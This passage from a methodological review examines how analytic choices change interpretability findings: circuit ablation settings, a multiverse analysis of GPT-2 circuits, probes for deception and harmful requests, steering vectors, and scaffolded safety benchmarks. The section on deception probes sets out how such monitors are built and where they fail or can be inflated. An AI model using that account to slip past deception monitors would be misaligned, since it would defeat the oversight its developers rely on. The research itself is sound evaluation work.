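| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average | Higher |

With edge ablation at the circuit's own token positions, the median score was well above 100%, so the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. This worried Miller and colleagues because this test best matches Wang's hypothesis, which is about edges at particular positions.

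The order of averaging can change the score. Suppose *d* falls from 4 to 3 on one sentence and rises from 1 to 1.5 on another. Averaging *d* first gives a fall from 2.5 to 2.25, for a score of 90%. Scoring each sentence first gives 75% and 150%, which average 112.5%. In the real data, a few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's *d* was close to zero.

Some of these choices have a right answer. For example, a circuit made of edges should be tested by ablating edges. The replacement value is harder to choose because it changes the task the circuit has to perform. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only each token's position. Resample ablation replaces the position with the identical value from another input, so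 it has no effect and the edge doesn't count as part of the circuit. Zero ablation deletes the position and breaks the program, so the edge does count.

In an earlier comparison, three automatic methods searched for a circuit using resample ablation but were graded against the zero-ablation circuit, and all three appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues graded them against the resample-ablation circuit instead and found that all three had recovered it perfectly.

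For IOI, zero ablation gives a circuit that includes the mechanism for deciding that a name comes next. Mean ablation leaves that mechanism in place, so the resulting circuit covers only how the model picks the right name. Choosing between the two is a Type N decision in Del Giudice and Gangestad's terms, but researchers have not treated it as one. Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies and found that no two used the same combination of methods.

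### A multiverse of circuits

In August 2026, a pre-registered multiverse analysis varied many such choices together, again with GPT-2 small and IOI. The EU AI Act motivated it, because the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation on how their systems reach decisions. A provider could offer a circuit as evidence, and the analysts wanted to know whether two competent people using the same software on the same model, but with different defensible settings, would file the same statement.

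The researchers varied seven choices, including the evaluation metric and the random seed, and took every option from a published implementation. This gave 15,840 specifications. Before the main run, they put the list of options, the analysis plan and the thresholds for their conclusions in a timestamped public record. A fixed program then converted each circuit into a structured statement covering, among other things, its size and the layers it occupies, so that differences in wording could not create disagreements.

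Of the 15,840 specifications, 7,561 produced a statement. The analysts summarized the disagreement with the flip rate. If *n<sub>c</sub>* specifications lead to claim *c* and there are *N* in total, the flip rate is

*F* = 1 − Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *n<sub>c</sub>*(*n<sub>c</sub>* − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

The subtracted term is the probability that two different specifications agree. Suppose that, of ten specifications, five produce one claim, three produce a second, and two produce a third. Of the 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs, 20 + 6 + 2 = 28 agree, so *F* is 1 − 28/90, or 0.69. The modal share, the share of specifications that produce the most common claim, is 50%.

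In the real multiverse, *F* was 0.73 and the modal share was 41%. If the other 59% of specifications had all led to the same rival claim, *F* would have been 0.48, so the specifications must have led to more than two different claims.

The obvious remedy is to standardize the choice that matters most, which was the evaluation metric. With the metric fixed, *F* was still 0.59.

### The effect of circuit size

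A rule for setting the cutoff determined each circuit's size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's roughly 32,500 edges. Because the statement included size, two circuits could count as disagreeing only because their sizes differed. When the analysts removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, *F* fell to about 0.27, the largest reduction from any single change.

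They also repeated the comparison with random circuits of each size. The table gives the flip rates.

| Edges in circuit | Specifications | Discovered circuits | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 489 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 519 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 242 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 199 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 236 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 380 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 312 | 0.57 | 0 |
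| 5,000 | 625 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0 | 0 |

The figure of 0.27 combines two different groups. All circuits with 5,000 or more edges, which make up more than a third of the specifications, led to the same statement. Among pairs of equal-sized circuits with up to 2,000 edges, the flip rate was about 0.45. The perfect agreement among the largest circuits isn't reassuring, because random circuits of that size agreed perfectly too.

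Discovered circuits with up to 200 edges were more stable than random ones, so the search methods find something consistent. Discovered circuits with 500 to 2,000 edges were less stable than random ones. A random set of 1,000 edges is probably spread across the layers in much the same way every time, while different search settings favor different layers. Pooling all the sizes hid this pattern, and the analysts warn that circuit size distorted several of their overall figures.

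More than half of the specifications produced no statement and were discarded, many more for some metrics than for others. One of the software's seven documented search objectives did not run on this task at all. The exact value of *F* therefore depends on which specifications produced a statement. But even if every discarded specification had produced the most common claim, the modal share would have risen only to 72%, which is still a lot of disagreement for a regulatory filing.

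The software also lacks at least one defensible ablation method. Adding options would lower the flip rate if they mostly led to the most common claim, so the analysts are wrong to infer from this gap that 0.73 is a lower bound for the field as a whole.

The multiverse covers one small model and one task. The analysts registered a smaller replication on Pythia-160m, a model with a different architecture, but had not run it when they reported these results. They expect the flip rate to differ in larger models but do not predict whether it will be higher or lower.

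### An acceptance rule for filings

The analysts propose a rule for deciding when a regulator should accept a statement based on a circuit. The provider lists every defensible option, with a citation for each, and publishes the program that converts circuits into statements. It then runs all the specifications and calculates the modal share, *π*\*. The statement is acceptable at tolerance *α* if

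*π*\* ≥ 1 − *α*

With a tolerance of 10%, at least 90% of specifications must agree. The IOI statement had a modal share of 41%, so it would pass only if the regulator tolerated 59% disagreement. The provider must also report *F*, the share of specifications discarded under each option, and separate results for groups such as circuits of equal size.

A regulator could apply this rule without deciding which ablation method is correct. But the modal share has the same weakness as the share of significant results in a specification curve, because a provider can raise it by listing several minor variants of an option that supports the statement. Requiring citations makes this harder, though a large literature contains many variants to cite. The rule also treats zero and mean ablation as interchangeable if both are on the list, even though they measure different things.

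Another weakness is that statements with little content pass easily. In the GPT-2 multiverse, the statement for circuits with 10,000 edges had a modal share of 100%, so it would pass at any tolerance. A random selection of edges would have passed as well. A better rule would also require that random circuits of the same size rarely produce the statement.

### Different circuits or different mechanisms?

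Circuits can differ in their edges and still perform the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a copying task. The model reads a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated tokens, then A B C again, and has to predict D. The task was run with tokens from four frequency groups, ranging from rare to common, and with a mixed control condition. The rule is the same in every condition, so there is little reason to expect different mechanisms.

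They used ACDC, an automatic search that removes an edge if ablating it changes the model's output by less than a threshold. They ran it on five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, under five conditions with three sets of examples each, and obtained 75 circuits. They compared pairs of circuits by Jaccard index, the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. In the largest model, circuits from different conditions had an average index of 0.37.

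Some edges appeared in the circuits for only one condition. If these edges handled rare tokens, for example, they should help mainly with rare tokens. Bayat Makou and colleagues added them to the core of edges common to all conditions and measured the gain in accuracy. In the largest model, accuracy rose 76 points on the edges' own condition and 73 on the others. Across all five models, the gain on other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own condition. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the common core lacked.

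Two further tests support a shared mechanism. When the researchers replaced one condition's last-token activations with another's in the four larger models, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time. They also trained small transformers to follow two rules that demonstrably relied on different components. Circuits for the two rules had an average Jaccard index of only 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, so the method can detect different mechanisms.

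The median Jaccard index between the GPT-2 analysts' circuits was 4%, so two circuits of 100 edges each would share about eight. The analysts anticipated the objection that their circuits might also be interchangeable, so they used the same measure as Bayat Makou and colleagues to check whether pairs of circuits answered the same examples correctly. The circuits agreed on 60% of examples.

Some agreement occurs by chance. Two circuits that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of examples. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

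*κ* = (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*)

where *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The GPT-2 circuits had a kappa of 0.015, so knowing which examples one circuit got right gives almost no information about which ones another got right. The analysts conclude that the circuits are not interchangeable.

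This conclusion is probably too strong. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size, and 51% is about chance for a choice between the two names. A third of the specifications produced circuits with only ten edges. If a circuit performs near chance, its right answers will not match another circuit's, but this mismatch isn't evidence that their mechanisms differ. Among the most accurate circuits, a low kappa means their few errors fall on different examples. This could happen if the circuits are incomplete copies of one mechanism, each missing different edges.

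The agreement figures in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* are also less informative than they look. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. The circuits' average accuracies were 88% to 96%, and circuits that accurate would agree on about 79% to 92% of examples even if their errors were independent. The evidence for one mechanism therefore comes from the experiments that transferred edges and activations between conditions.

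Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on IOI in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They searched GPT-2 for alternative circuits by penalizing edges that an earlier search had selected. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that each solved every IOI example with all other edges set to zero. The circuits shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Random circuits of those sizes would share about 46. The overlap is almost the same as the median in the GPT-2 multiverse, yet these two circuits agree on every example. Because the search penalized overlap, the result shows that such pairs exist but not that they are typical.

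Chen and colleagues describe their circuits as distinct mechanisms, while Bayat Makou and colleagues describe theirs as versions of one mechanism. They disagree partly about what counts as a mechanism. Chen and colleagues tell mechanisms apart by their edges, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues look at what the edges compute.

For a safety claim, a description of the algorithm is usually more useful than a list of edges, and it may also be more stable. In the copying task, most of the attention heads that find the earlier sequence and copy the next token were in the core common to all conditions. An analyst who reported that "the model finds the earlier sequence and copies what followed it" would probably have reached the same conclusion from any of these circuits, but a list of the edges would have differed. The GPT-2 multiverse tested statements about a circuit's location and size, but did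 not test whether statements about the algorithm would be more stable.

The studies also varied different choices. Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly changed the inputs and kept the search method fixed. In the four larger models, another method, EAP-IG, recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy at the same circuit size, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC. Their scores also depended on how they tested a circuit. Keeping all the outgoing edges of each selected component, instead of only the selected edges, raised the common core's accuracy by 85 points in the largest model. So their evidence for one mechanism doesn't mean that every reasonable analysis would find it.

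### Variation from the examples

Circuits also vary because researchers search for them with a limited set of examples. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026), an edge's importance in one example is how much the output changes when the researcher replaces the edge's activation with its value on an altered input. The edge's overall importance is the average over examples, so it has sampling error.

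Even when calculated exactly, an edge's importance in GPT-2 small varied across examples with a standard deviation of about half the mean. With edge attribution patching (EAP), a faster approximation that researchers commonly use, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 100 independent examples gives a standard error of 5% of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 10% if the two are equal. An error of that size can easily add or remove an edge close to the cutoff, but it doesn't matter for an edge far from it.

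Méloux and colleagues measured the effect with the bootstrap, which draws new data sets from the original examples with replacement. They used EAP-IG, a refinement of EAP, on three tasks and three models. The average Jaccard index between circuits from different draws was 0.56, so two circuits with 100 edges each would share about 72. When they paraphrased the prompts, the average was 0.80. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap draws.

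They also kept the examples fixed and changed the search settings. For Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, on a task where the model must name a later year than the one in the prompt, the search found a circuit of 28 edges under one setting and 10 under another. The two circuits shared only 3 edges, although they disagreed with the full model at similar rates, each on about a fifth of the prompts. The IOI results are less informative about how stable a good circuit would be, because the circuits reproduced the model poorly. All seven settings produced circuits of at most 12 edges, and every circuit disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts.

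More examples should reduce sampling error, but they can't help if several circuits explain the behavior equally well. Méloux and colleagues distinguish these two problems and acknowledge that their experiments measure instability but don't establish which problem causes it.

Keeping only the edges that appear consistently can reduce this instability. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) randomly delete examples from the data set, run the search on what remains, and repeat 1,000 times. An edge goes into the circuit if it appears in more than a share *τ* of the runs. If the runs are too divided, the method leaves the edge out and marks it as undecided.

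This procedure comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose each run deletes each example with probability *p*, and someone then changes *r* of the examples. With probability *p<sup>r</sup>*, a run deletes all the changed examples, and the change makes no difference to that run. The probability of selecting an edge can therefore fall by at most 1 − *p<sup>r</sup>*. It stays above one half as long as

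*r* ≤ log(1.5 − *τ*) / log *p*

With *τ* = 0.95 and *p* = 0.6, the right side is 1.17, so the guarantee covers one added, removed or replaced example. Covering 59 changes with the same *τ* would require deleting 99% of the examples in each run, which is feasible only with a large data set.

Anani and colleagues describe the certified circuit as provably unchanged, but this argument guarantees only that a certified edge will appear in more than half of the runs on the changed data. The edge might no longer reach the 95% threshold, so repeating the whole procedure could leave it undecided.

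The certified circuits were also smaller. On IOI in GPT-2 small, ordinary EAP-IG needed 30% of the model's edges to reach perfect accuracy, while the certified version needed 13%. On the task with years, the share fell from 4% to 1%. Because calculations were reused, 1,000 runs took only about 2.4 times as much computation as one.

The guarantee covers only changes to the examples. If one analyst certified a circuit under zero ablation and another certified one under mean ablation, the two circuits could still have few edges in common. Certifying the circuit in each specification could be useful in a multiverse analysis, however, because any remaining differences would be less likely to come from the particular examples and more likely to come from the choices under study.

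## Probes and steering vectors

A probe or a steering vector is a single direction in the activations of one layer, whereas a circuit can contain thousands of connections. A probe's score depends on how far an activation lies along its direction. Finding the direction still involves many choices.

| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| Training examples | Harmful and harmless requests, true and false statements, or the model's own answers |
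| System prompt | Different wordings of the instructions that create the contrast, such as "be honest" and "be deceptive" |
| Layer | Usually one, often near the middle |
| Tokens | The last token, or an average over some or all of them |
| Scaling | Raw, centered or standardized activations |
| Method | Difference of means, logistic regression or linear discriminant analysis |
| Threshold or strength | The score at which a probe raises an alarm, or how strongly to add a steering vector |

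Most steering vectors are computed as the difference of means between two groups of activations. Logistic regression fits the weights that best predict the label, and linear discriminant analysis adjusts the difference of means for how the activations vary within each group.

### Two thousand deception probes

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, varied four of these choices together to find out which matter for detecting deception. Their training method, taken from earlier work, gives a chat model a system prompt to be honest or deceptive, followed by a fixed answer such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal". The answer is the same under both prompts, so the probe can distinguish the two conditions only by how the system prompt changed the activations. They ignored the last five tokens of each answer to keep the probe from just learning whether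 the statement was true.

They had a language model write 57 pairs of system prompts. Of these, 34 reworded the plain contrast between honesty and dishonesty, 16 targeted particular kinds of deception, such as white lies or forgery, and 7 were controls for behaviors such as joking. They also varied the training statements (12 sets), the rule for which tokens to read (five rules), and the layer of Gemma 2 9B (three layers). They trained 2,000 probes on different combinations of these options and measured each one's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen deceptive answer higher than a randomly chosen honest one (0.5 is chance).

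An analysis of variance then divided up the differences in AUC. If *y<sub>i</sub>* is the AUC of probe *i*, *ȳ* is the average of all probes, and *ȳ<sub>g</sub>* is the average of the *n<sub>g</sub>* probes that share option *g*, the share of variance for one choice is

Σ<sub>*g*</sub> *n<sub>g</sub>*(*ȳ<sub>g</sub>* − *ȳ*)² / Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*y<sub>i</sub>* − *ȳ*)²

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
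|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Unexplained | 23.6% | 18.4% |

The 70.6% describes differences between these 2,000 probes. It doesn't mean that the system prompt supplies 70.6% of a probe's accuracy, and it depends on which options the researchers included. Suppose two prompts and three layers give these AUCs:

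| | Layer 20 | Layer 25 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Prompt B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

With only layers 20 and 25, the prompt accounts for 99% of the variance and the layer for 1%. Adding layer 2, where neither probe beats chance, cuts the prompt's share to 27% and raises the layer's to 60%. The remaining 13% arises because the prompt's effect now depends on the layer. Natarajan and colleagues compared dozens of prompts but only layers 20, 25 and 31, so their result doesn't show that the layer hardly matters in general.

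*Grounding Probes* (2026), which covers probes for hallucinated answers, reports that averaging over the answer's tokens beat reading a single position in all 28 combinations of layer and model. The gain in AUC was at least 0.1 even when each method used its own best layer. Natarajan and colleagues' five token rules all pool several tokens, so their sweep left out single-position reading, the option that did worse in *Grounding Probes*.

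The prompts are not all interchangeable either. "Always tell the truth" and "Be honest in your responses" are, which makes them a Type E choice in Del Giudice and Gangestad's terms, but prompts about white lies and forgery target different things. Part of the 70.6% may therefore reflect differences in what the probes were meant to detect. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect the intent to deceive rather than the content of an answer. The variance shares don't show this, because a probe that reacted to role-playing would also depend heavily on the system prompt, and the standard probe did flag many harmless pieces of fiction.

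### Picking the winner afterward

Natarajan and colleagues next fixed the layer, tokens and training statements and compared system prompts on ten test datasets. The standard prompt pair from earlier work had an average AUC of 0.689. The pair that did best on separate validation examples reached 0.721. When they chose the targeted probe that did best on each test dataset, the average was 0.797.

Luck probably inflates the last figure, 0.797, as it does the score of a winning prompt format. If 16 probes all had a true AUC of 0.70 and their measured AUCs had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.04, the best would score about 0.77 on average. Real errors are correlated because the probes score the same answers, which reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge this by calling 0.797 a ceiling.

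One dataset also contributes almost a third of the gain over the standard prompt. On its questions, which push the model to answer falsely when it can answer correctly, the AUC rose from 0.374 to 0.697. A score of 0.374 is worse than chance, so the standard probe usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Reversing the probe's sign would have given 0.626 without a new prompt, but only labeled examples would have shown that the sign needed reversing.

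Some of the advantage of targeted probes is real. Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half at random, chose the best of 16 probes on one half and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also created test data for each of the 16 kinds of deception. The probe designed for each kind beat the standard probe in 12 cases but was among the top three in only 8. Knowing the kind of deception in advance therefore helps, but not reliably enough to count on matching the best probe's performance.

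Choosing the best layer causes the same bias. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports the layer with the highest score on its held-out test, but labels this a "descriptive maximum" and advises practitioners to choose the layer using a small, separate set of examples. A multiverse analysis avoids this bias if it reports all the layers, or if it treats the selection rule as part of each specification and applies it only to training data.

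### Centering and scaling

Centering subtracts the average activation from every activation. It doesn't change a difference of means, as *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) points out, because it subtracts the same vector from both means. It also has little effect on most probes, since they include a constant that absorbs the shift.

Standardizing also divides each entry by its standard deviation, which can greatly change the direction. Suppose two groups' averages differ by 10 in one entry and by 1 in another, and those entries have standard deviations of 100 and 1. The raw difference, (10, 1), points mostly along the first entry. After standardizing, the difference is (0.1, 1), which points mostly along the second, where the groups are much better separated.

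*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) shows how unstable results from raw activations can be. Tsatsos computed the direction from safe to unsafe requests in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and in a model derived from it, leaving out a different group of requests each time. With raw activations, the cosine similarity between the two models' directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 because a few very large entries dominated it. Two reasonable ways of scaling the activations gave results within 0.013 of each other.

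Tsatsos left out the BOS token, which may have contributed. Tsatsos also averaged over the last eight tokens of each request, and some requests, such as "How can I kill a person?", are so short that this average probably includes the first word. Massive activations can appear there when there is no BOS token.

Scaling also affects whether two probes seem to agree. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on different kinds of truth and falsehood and tested each on the others. They compared the probes' weight vectors *w<sub>A</sub>* and *w<sub>B</sub>* with a cosine that takes into account Σ, the covariance of the test activations:

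*w<sub>A</sub>*ᵀΣ*w<sub>B</sub>* / √(*w<sub>A</sub>*ᵀΣ*w<sub>A</sub>* × *w<sub>B</sub>*ᵀΣ*w<sub>B</sub>*)

For example, the probe vectors (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they look almost opposite. If the first entry has a variance of 100, the second a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or 0.83. The probes give similar scores because their weights differ only on the entry that barely varies. In the real data, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe worked on another kind of truth, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

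### When geometry changes the finding

In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) tested whether how activations are distributed can change a study's conclusion. They measured how much each of 21 models shares representations across languages. In most models, activations point in nearly the same direction whatever the text, and a few directions account for most of the variance.

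One measure, λ, keeps only the directions that account for 98% of the variance, then counts how often a token fits another language's cluster better than its own. Another, ILO, uses all the directions and checks whether a token's nearest neighbors come from other languages. The transfer score is a model's average accuracy in other languages after training on a task in English.

| Model | Directions kept for λ | λ | ILO | Transfer score |
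|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 2 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 2 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| XGLM 4.5B | 1,702 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| OPT 6.7B | 3,477 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.41 |

XGLM's λ scores suggest that it shares as little between languages as OPT, whose training text was mostly English, but XGLM's ILO and transfer scores are close to BLOOM's. High λ scores are misleading too. In the layers of Qwen3 and BLOOM with high λ, probes could not identify the language from the two directions kept when computing λ, but they identified it with 96% to 99% accuracy from the discarded directions.

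Centering changed the ILO results by an average of only 0.003. It would not fix λ either, because the standard method for finding the directions of greatest variance already centers the data. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the analyst lets a few high-variance directions dominate. Holmström and colleagues recommend reporting how many directions contain most of the variance and how similar random activations are to each other, so that readers can spot the problem.

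### A rotated direction and a working probe

Tsatsos mainly tested whether a probe trained on a base model still works on models derived from it. He trained a probe for harmful requests on each of four base models, then applied it unchanged to a version trained on another model's reasoning (the distilled model) and to the developer's chat model. The table shows how far the direction from safe to unsafe requests rotated and how much the probe's AUC changed.

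| Base model | Distilled: angle | Distilled: AUC change | Chat: angle | Chat: AUC change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

A probe's scores change only with movement along its weight vector, so rotation into other directions does not affect them. A researcher who compared only the angles might have concluded that each new model needs a new probe.

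The test data mattered much more. The base models' probes had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest, whose safe requests deliberately contain alarming words, but 0.67 to 0.84 on OR-Bench. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe requests in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic ones in OR-Bench. A claim that a probe "catches 90% of harmful requests" could be false on another reasonable test set even if the probe's AUC did not drop.

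### Seven prompts, seven steering vectors

The direction is just as uncertain for steering vectors. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, trained vectors for 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B Chat, using multiple-choice questions. Each training prompt included at least one of an instruction, five worked examples, and the answer itself, and Braun used all seven possible combinations.

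Vectors for the same behavior from different prompt types had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Sampling error can't explain this, because two vectors from the same prompt type had a cosine similarity above 0.99 when each came from at least 200 examples. One likely cause is that Braun read the activation at the answer token when the prompt included the answer, but at the point where the model was about to answer when it didn't.

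Despite these differences, every prompt type shifted the model toward the desired answers on average, and none was clearly best. Behaviors that were easy to steer with one type were usually easy to steer with the others. But vectors from different prompt types did not reliably work on the same questions, and in some pairs, one vector tended to work where the other failed. Depending on the prompt type, steering shifted the model away from the desired answer on 29% to 43% of questions.

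Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation for how different vectors can steer a model in the same way. For small changes, the effect of adding *v* to an activation is approximately *Jv*, where the matrix *J* describes how the output responds to changes in the activation. If *Jv*<sub>0</sub> = 0, then *v* and *v* + *v*<sub>0</sub> have the same effect. For example, if the output depends only on the first of an activation's two entries, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) steer identically, although their cosine similarity is 0.20.

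They also compared two ways of computing steering vectors for five traits in two models. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the steered texts differed little on each trait. This is weaker evidence than Braun's because two vectors will also produce similar texts if neither has much effect, which is a particular concern when the vectors point in partly opposite directions.

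These results support a claim such as "adding a vector trained this way makes the model agree more often, on average", but not the claim that the model represents agreement along one particular direction or that the vector will work on a given request. Braun's evidence comes from one older model, and he tested every vector on prompts in a single format, which may have favored vectors trained in that format.

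A direction that predicts well may steer poorly. Ying and colleagues found directions that separated true from false statements across all the domains they tested, but adding these directions to the activations slightly worsened the model's answers, while adding directions specific to one domain improved them.

### Steering with SAE features

A researcher can also steer with a feature from a sparse autoencoder, which comes with a label that describes what it supposedly represents. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried this in Llama 3.1 8B with public SAEs for all 32 layers. Some features worked as labeled. Strengthening a coffee feature in layer 18 changed the completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. Others gave different results as the strength changed:

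| Feature label | Layer | Strength | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of coffee on health | 15 | 5 | The favorite drink is coffee |
| | | 6 | Hot tea, with coffee mentioned later |
| | | 8 | Hot tea again, and the grammar starts to break down |
| Tennis | 16 | 1 | The favorite sport changes from baseball to soccer |
| | | 2 | Tennis |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | 18 | 2, 5 and 10 | The example of a bird is an American robin |

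Steering in early layers tended to produce chaotic text, while steering in late layers had little effect. Three features, one each in layers 6, 19 and 29, had the label "references to coffee", but they responded to different words and steered the model differently. The one in layer 29 responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin", and suppressing it made the model write "casket" instead.

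Feature activation also depended on context. A feature labeled as drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", did not activate on the word "coffee" alone but did on "cup of poison". Some features were most active on the BOS token, which was not mentioned in their labels. An analyst who picks a feature by its label may therefore find the consequences hard to predict.

Ronge and colleagues present selected examples, which show that these failures happen but not how common they are. They also sampled tokens at temperature 0.5 with only one random seed, so the switch from baseball to soccer at strength 1 might be due to chance rather than the tennis feature. Running each prompt with many seeds, with and without steering, would distinguish these explanations.

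## Safety evaluations: which conclusions survive

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, applied specification-curve analysis to four safety benchmarks. The study tested how safety scores change when a model works inside a scaffold, which is software that turns one model call into a longer process. Six models, among them Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, answered the same 2,617 questions in four setups:

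- **Direct:** the model answers in a single call.
- **ReAct:** the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools, such as a calculator.
- **Multi-agent:** a second copy of the model criticizes the answer, and the first copy may revise it once.
- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call, and combines the results.

This produced 62,808 answers. Gringras analyzed 60,112 of them and excluded the other 2,696, mostly because one batch labeled Gemini 3 Pro had come from an older Gemini model.

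A "safe" answer means something different on each benchmark. BBQ has short passages that invite a stereotyped answer, and TruthfulQA has questions about common misconceptions. A set drawn from XSTest and OR-Bench contains 125 dangerous requests that the model should refuse and 375 harmless ones that it should answer. The fourth benchmark tests sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses.

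Across all four benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers were safe. The rate was 68.6% with map-reduce, a drop of 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), and 75.0% with the multi-agent setup, a drop of 0.8 points (0.2 to 1.5). Both drops are statistically significant, but only the map-reduce drop holds up when the analysis changes.

### A drop in all 18 specifications

Before collecting data, Gringras listed 29 analytic choices, including the judge model, the length at which to cut off responses, and the number of sub-questions in map-reduce. The primary specification curve covers three choices about which answers to count:

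- all benchmarks, all but sycophancy, or all but XSTest/OR-Bench
- all models, all but Opus, or all but DeepSeek V3.2
- unreadable answers counted as unsafe, or left out

These give 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 specifications, and map-reduce was significantly less safe than direct answering in every one. Leaving out Opus, for instance, reduces the drop to 5.6 points. The results for each benchmark show where the drop comes from (changes from direct answering, in percentage points):

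| Benchmark | Questions | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 800 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest/OR-Bench | 500 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | 500 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| All four | 2,617 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

All 18 specifications include TruthfulQA, which accounts for most of the drop in safety. If we weight the other three benchmarks by their number of answers, map-reduce lowers safety by less than 2 points. Without TruthfulQA, map-reduce would probably still lower safety, but by much less.

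The 18 specifications also use the same answers from the same scaffold, so they can't show whether another version of map-reduce would cause the same loss. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and in Gringras's version the final call receives the answer options but the calls that answer the sub-questions almost never do. When Gringras added the options to every call and reran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, 91% of the loss disappeared for Opus, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral Large 2 and 40% for GPT-5.2. Llama recovered nothing, though it had lost only 7.5 points. These percentages are imprecise, and the interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 4% to 67%.

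A small test with LangChain, a popular toolkit for building such systems, supports the same conclusion. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, Gringras's map-reduce lowered accuracy by 28 points, while LangChain's version, which includes the original question in every call, lowered it by 4. The evidence therefore supports the claim that Gringras's map-reduce scaffold lowers scores on these benchmarks, but it is much weaker evidence that splitting up a task makes a model less safe.

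### A result that changes sign

Gringras also ran an exploratory curve with 384 specifications, varying nine choices across five of the models. The multi-agent setup was significantly safer than direct answering in 74.2% of these specifications, although the main analysis found it significantly less safe.

Both can be true because the overall figure of −0.8 averages large effects in opposite directions. The critic lowered scores on BBQ by 7.6 points and raised them on TruthfulQA by 4.1, so the sign of the average depends on how much weight each benchmark gets. Dropping BBQ would change the average to about +2.3, and dropping TruthfulQA would change it to about −3.2. Semken and Rossell found the same problem of opposite effects canceling in the research on teenagers and technology.

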